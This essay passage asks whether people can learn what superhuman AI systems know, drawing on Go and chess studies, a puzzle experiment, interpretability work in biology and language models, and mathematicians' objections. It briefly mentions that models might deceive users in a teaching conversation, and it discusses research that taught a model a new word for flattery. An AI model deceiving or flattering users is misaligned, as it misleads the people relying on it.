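The clearest evidence comes from Go, where the best professionals were stronger than any program until AlphaGo. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. A superhuman program estimated the chance of winning after each player's move and after the move the program preferred. If these chances were 47 and 50 percent, for example, the player's move was three percentage points worse. The comparison used 58 billion simulated game patterns, or about 10,000 per decision.

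Go professionals began to make significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that had not appeared in earlier recorded games, and the novelty of a move became more closely associated with its quality. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to break with tradition and explore.

A player could also score well by memorising the openings a program plays most often, and those moves would count as novel the first time a person used them. The researchers tested for this and still favour exploration as the explanation. But their study has no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, and they scored the quality of moves with the same kind of program the players were learning from. Some of the improvement could therefore be players coming to agree more with the programs' evaluations.

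The evidence from chess is weaker. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) reports anecdotally that top players had started to push their h-pawns more often. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in June 2019 that AlphaZero's influence had made him "a very different player in terms of style". In 2022, the economists González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta studied whether top players had adopted AlphaZero's ideas. *Diversifying AI* (2023) cites their study to support the claim that AlphaZero has influenced the style of professionals, but Schut and colleagues cite it only as raising preliminary questions.

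Players can change their style without playing better. In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) used engines to judge the quality of 11.6 million decisions by elite players. They looked for sudden improvements in two periods: the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet spread, and the late 2010s, when engines began to use neural networks. Decisions mostly improved at a steady rate over four decades, and only the youngest top players made marked gains in the late 1990s. According to the abstract, neural-network engines have had no significant effect on the best players so far, but the introduction describes a marked improvement in the late 2010s as well. These statements are hard to reconcile, so the study is weak evidence on whether neural-network engines have improved elite play.

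If the abstract is right, the two games plausibly differ because chess players had less left to learn from AlphaZero. They had already been training with superhuman engines for more than a decade, while Go professionals first faced a superhuman program in 2016.

Elo ratings can't show whether all players have improved, because they depend only on results against other rated players. A player rated 2700 has an expected score of 0.64 against one rated 2600. If both improve by the equivalent of 50 points, the expected score is still 0.64 and neither rating should change. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) found a pattern of this kind after much stronger neural-network engines became free in the autumn of 2020. By the end of 2021, the share of draws in classical chess had risen by about four percentage points, while the distribution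 of ratings had changed little.

We would expect more draws if both sides made fewer mistakes, but also if both had memorised more engine-approved openings that lead to equal positions, which would require no new understanding. The pandemic also disrupted tournaments in the same period.

Copying an engine's moves has another limit, which affects weaker players most. An engine's evaluation of a position assumes that the player will follow it with very accurate moves. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that the recommended sequences are often too hard for most players to carry out, so the evaluation is of little practical use to them. AlphaZero's 31.Qa1 poses this problem even for a grandmaster, because it depends on a knight sacrifice several moves later.

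### A strategy that outlasted its machines

In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,155 people online and assigned some to learn from a machine and others to do without one, which none of the studies above could do. They also tested whether people would keep a machine's discovery after the machine was removed.

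The task was a small puzzle. A player made ten moves through a network of 12 points, and each link earned or cost some number of points. The next links became visible only when the player reached them. An obvious way to play was to keep taking links worth 200, for up to 2,000 points in total. The best links were worth 400, but a player could reach them only by accepting at least three losses of 50 first. The highest possible score was therefore

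$$3\times(-50)+7\times 400 = 2{,}650$$

The better strategy trails for most of the game. After three moves, it has lost 150 points, while the obvious strategy has earned 600. It is still behind after six moves, at 1,050 to 1,200, and takes the lead only on the seventh, at 1,450 to 1,400. A player who gives up after one or two losses will conclude that taking losses doesn't lead to a higher score.

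The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were small neural networks that had learned the task by trial and error. Each player in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched and copied that player's solutions to four puzzles, then solved new puzzles for the next generation to watch. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

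Of the 600 people in populations without machines, one discovered the better strategy, and four learned it from that person. In the populations with machines, 90 percent of the first learners chose a machine to copy. In nine of these 15 populations, at least one person in every later generation used the better strategy. In the other six, people learned it from the machines and then lost it.

People in the populations with machines earned about 405 points more per puzzle in the generation that learned directly from the machines, and about 229 more three generations later. The second figure is uncertain (95 percent interval 72 to 407), but it suggests that more than half of the benefit survived. In each generation, about 30 to 50 percent of the people also wrote that one should accept losses, although they knew that nobody would pass their notes on.

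The machines in this experiment had no advantage in calculation while playing. They saw only the next links, as people did, and didn't plan ahead. They had knowledge, in the sense of the previous section, which they had gained by practising on 1,000 puzzles in the time a person needed for six. The experiment is therefore fairly clean evidence that people can gain knowledge from a machine by watching it, and use it on puzzles they have never seen.

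The experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues doesn't show how often machine discoveries will last among people, because the researchers adjusted the task until one did. In pilot studies, people found simple strategies without help and couldn't learn strategies that required long and precise sequences of moves. The researchers infer that a machine's discovery lasts only if people are unlikely to make it themselves, can learn it, and can see that it improves their performance. In their computer simulation, adding machines made no lasting difference when learners copied someone at random instead of the best performer.

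The number of learners also matters. Suppose all eight people in a generation copy someone who knows the strategy, and each has a 40 percent chance of learning it. The chance that nobody does is 0.6⁸, or about 2 percent, so the strategy has a 93 percent chance of surviving four generations. If each person's chance of learning it is only 10 percent, the strategy's chance of surviving falls to about 11 percent. But with 100 learners per generation, even a 10 percent chance is nearly always enough. A concept that only one grandmaster in ten could learn from AlphaZero might therefore still enter human chess, even if it looked like a failure in a study of four players.

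AlphaZero's concepts meet the third condition less easily than the puzzle strategy does. In the puzzle, accepting losses leads to a higher score within ten moves, but playing 9.Bg5 instead of 9.Be3 might change the result of a few games out of a hundred. A player who tried it twice and lost would have little reason to continue.

### What opening the network adds

Schut and colleagues argue that people who learn from behaviour are biased because they have to decide what to look at. Players mostly consult an engine about particular positions or look for patterns in AlphaZero's games, and in both cases they notice what their existing ideas prepare them to notice. A concept vector can group positions that no player would have thought to put together.

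In the chess study, examining AlphaZero's internal workings added a way to choose examples. The addition was modest, because the examples were lines of play that anyone could have obtained from AlphaZero without looking inside it. The study had no control group, so nobody knows how much this selection method helped the grandmasters.

A more ambitious proposal is to extract knowledge directly from a network. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, suggested using them as a microscope for looking at the world. Evan Hubinger described the idea as "microscope AI" in a 2020 overview of 11 proposals for building advanced AI safely. Developers would train a model to predict a set of data and use interpretability tools to check that it wasn't carrying out any optimisation of its own. They would then use the tools to find out what the model had learned about the data, and people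 would act on that knowledge instead of putting the model in charge of anything.

The proposal is attractive for safety because a model that takes no actions has few ways to do harm. Its drawback is that decisions remain only as good as the people who make them. In the chess study, the grandmasters still missed about half the moves that AlphaZero found after their lesson. AlphaZero also doesn't fit the proposal's first step, because its search is an optimisation. Schut's team needed that search both to find the concepts and to produce the lessons.

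Biology has better examples of the microscope. In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire, where Thomas McGrath now works, and Prima Mente, which develops AI for brain diseases, described their study of a model called Pleiades. Prima Mente had trained it on DNA, including the fragments that dying cells release into the blood, and it could help distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people without it. The researchers examined which information the model relied on and found that the lengths of the fragments were important.

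Cancer researchers already used fragment lengths, but the connection with Alzheimer's was new. To check it, the team built a much simpler classifier from the fragment lengths and found that it also worked on an independent group of patients. This is a stronger test than asking whether the explanation sounds right, because the classifier had to work without the network that had revealed the connection. The result doesn't explain why the disease would change the fragments, and a difference in the patients' ages or in how clinics handled the blood could produce a similar signal, though this becomes less likely with each further group of patients on which the classifier works.

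A 2025 study of proteins by Elana Simon and James Zou shows how much of what researchers find in a network is already known. They applied sparse autoencoders to ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences, and found up to 2,548 features in a layer that matched known biological concepts. The matches covered 143 concepts in all. Some features also responded to proteins whose database entries lacked the corresponding label, which let the researchers propose the missing labels. A biologist can check such a proposal against other databases or in the laboratory, but it only applies a known concept to another protein.

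AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, solves problems that biologists couldn't solve for decades, but it has so far taught people less than its results would suggest. Brinkmann and colleagues count it as an example of a discovery that people can't learn, since it has not led to new human intuitions about how proteins fold. Their claim that people can't learn it is too strong, because it may be that nobody has extracted such intuitions yet. AlphaFold does show that people can use a system's answers every day without absorbing the knowledge behind them.

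### New words and models that teach

Unlike AlphaZero's concepts, the Alzheimer's finding can be stated in a sentence. Schut and colleagues avoided this problem by relying on chess champions' ability to learn patterns from examples, but they note that other fields may need new language. Been Kim has since worked on such language with John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and others.

In a 2025 position paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people and machines divide the world up differently, so existing words will often miss what a machine represents. They propose neologisms, or new words, for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn. A good neologism is general enough to use in many contexts and specific enough to be precise. In chess, for example, "good move" would be too vague, and a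 word for the exact position after 9.Bg5 would be too narrow.

The method works on language models, which represent each word as a list of numbers. The researchers add a new word and adjust only its numbers until the model responds as intended when a request includes the word. In a model that uses 4,000 numbers per word, training changes only 4,000 of the model's billions of numbers. The researchers' first examples were a word that controlled the length of the model's answers and one that made its answers more varied.

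Like a concept vector, a new word of this kind is a list of numbers that stands for a concept, but people can also use the word in a sentence, combine it with other words, and ask the model what it means. Later in 2025, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Kim and colleagues taught a model new words for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, then asked it to describe each word in ordinary language. They checked each description by giving it to the model in place of the new word and measuring whether the model behaved in the same way.

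The check tests only whether a description works on the model. Some descriptions contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, words that had the right effect on the model although people would see no connection between them and the behaviour. A person would learn nothing from such a description. The teachability filter for chess concepts has the same weakness.

The concepts in these experiments, such as flattery, were also ones that people had chosen. This is sensible for testing a method, but no neologism has yet taught people a superhuman concept. For a neologism to do so, the examples would have to come from the machine, as they did in chess, and people would have to do better at some task after learning the word.

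Kim, Hewitt and colleagues proposed a further step, agentic interpretability, in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025). In this approach a language model teaches the user, whereas most interpretability research treats a network as an object to inspect. Over a long conversation, the model learns what the user knows and adapts its explanations, while the user comes to understand the model better. A grandmaster who favoured 9.Be3 could ask what was wrong with the move and get a different answer from the one a beginner would get.

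The tradeoff is that a conversation is less complete, since it covers only what the teacher chooses to mention. The authors therefore consider the approach less suitable for safety-critical cases in which a model might deceive its users. They also expect it to be hard to evaluate, because the person's replies are part of the method. If one student learns a concept and another doesn't, the cause may be the model, the student or how the conversation went.

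Even when a model is not being deceptive, its explanation of its own reasoning may be fluent but wrong, which is why Schut's team gave the grandmasters no verbal explanations. Researchers can address this problem by testing how well students solve new problems after the teaching and comparing them with a control group that talked to the model about something else.

### Solutions that nobody understands

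These attempts assume that there is something for people to understand. Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, warns that this assumption may fail. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt that the magazine published on November 30 from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*. In the excerpt, Krenn expects computers to soon find solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because the purpose of physics is to understand everything from first principles.

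Krenn worries that even if researchers extract a law from a network and write it down correctly, they might not see why it holds or how to think with it. For example, an equation with 400 terms could predict an experiment perfectly without helping a physicist reason about the next one.

He argues, however, that tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. This would help only if the pieces were ideas that a person can use again elsewhere, which is close to what Schut and colleagues mean by a unit of knowledge. Smaller steps alone aren't enough, because a student can check every step of a long calculation and still not understand it.

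Mathematicians have raised a similar complaint about results they already have. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object to companies using famous problems as benchmarks because, in their view, solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

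Proving a famous conjecture used to be a good proxy for advancing mathematicians' understanding, because a person who proved one nearly always had to develop new ideas and could explain them to others. When a machine produces the proof, mathematicians may learn nothing from it, even if a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, establishes that the result is true.

A correct proof could still be excellent to study. Mathematicians can reread it, simplify it and ask which steps are essential, just as players replay AlphaZero's games. The declaration doesn't refute this, but somebody must be willing to spend the time, and few people will be if companies and journals reward only the first solution.

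Kim also has a more personal reason for making the effort. In the excerpt, she says she wants her young children to become experts in something and to keep their agency and the satisfaction of understanding it deeply. Newsroom America also reports doubts raised in the excerpt about her approach: there is no guarantee that people will learn anything from complex scientific networks, and science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. Scientists would also be dissatisfied with a method they could use but couldn't fully explain to their peers, whereas a grandmaster can win a game with a move like 22...Bc6 without being able to explain it.

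### What chess supplied

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because its long written record gives a good estimate of what people know, and because ratings measure skill. For teaching, three other features mattered more. AlphaZero could judge an answer cheaply, some people were strong enough to follow its ideas, and a lesson fitted into a few short lines of play. The other cases have these features to very different degrees:

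| Case | Checking an answer | Learners | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's concepts | Quick, if one trusts AlphaZero | A few top grandmasters | A position and a line of play |
| Go after AlphaGo | Quick, if one trusts the program | Professionals | Positions and whole games |
| Puzzles of Brinkmann and colleagues | Immediate, from the score | Almost anyone | Ten moves |
| Alzheimer's and DNA fragments | Slow, needs new patients | Medical researchers | None short, since the pattern is statistical |
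| New words for language models | Quick, from the model's response | Anyone who uses the model | Short texts |
| Proofs found by AI | Quick, once formal | Specialists | Often long |
| Krenn's future physics | By experiment, often slow | Possibly nobody | No obvious equivalent |

The learners' level of skill may be the hardest feature to reproduce in other fields. Schut and colleagues borrow an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help from someone more capable. They suggest that some of AlphaZero's knowledge lies in this zone for the best grandmasters. The same knowledge may be beyond a club player even with help, and the knowledge in a future physics model may be beyond everyone.

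Learners can use an easy check to find out whether an answer is right, but it can't give them the idea they need to reach the next one. Formal mathematics has a better check than chess, since a proof assistant can verify a proof without anyone having to trust the system that found it, yet some Fields medallists still complain of a lack of understanding.

The Alzheimer's result shows that a short description can make up for missing examples. Doctors would learn nothing about fragment lengths from a single blood sample, but they don't need a feel for the lengths if they know what to measure. "Accept losses early" works the same way, and the people in the puzzle experiment could write it down after watching a few solutions.

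AlphaZero's concepts lack a description like this, so the grandmasters had to learn from examples, which had to be short, easy to mark, and within their ability. Some of these conditions are probably unnecessary in a field where the machine's knowledge can be put into a sentence. Learning from AlphaFold is harder because nobody has put its knowledge into a sentence, and a protein with thousands of atoms is not a short example.
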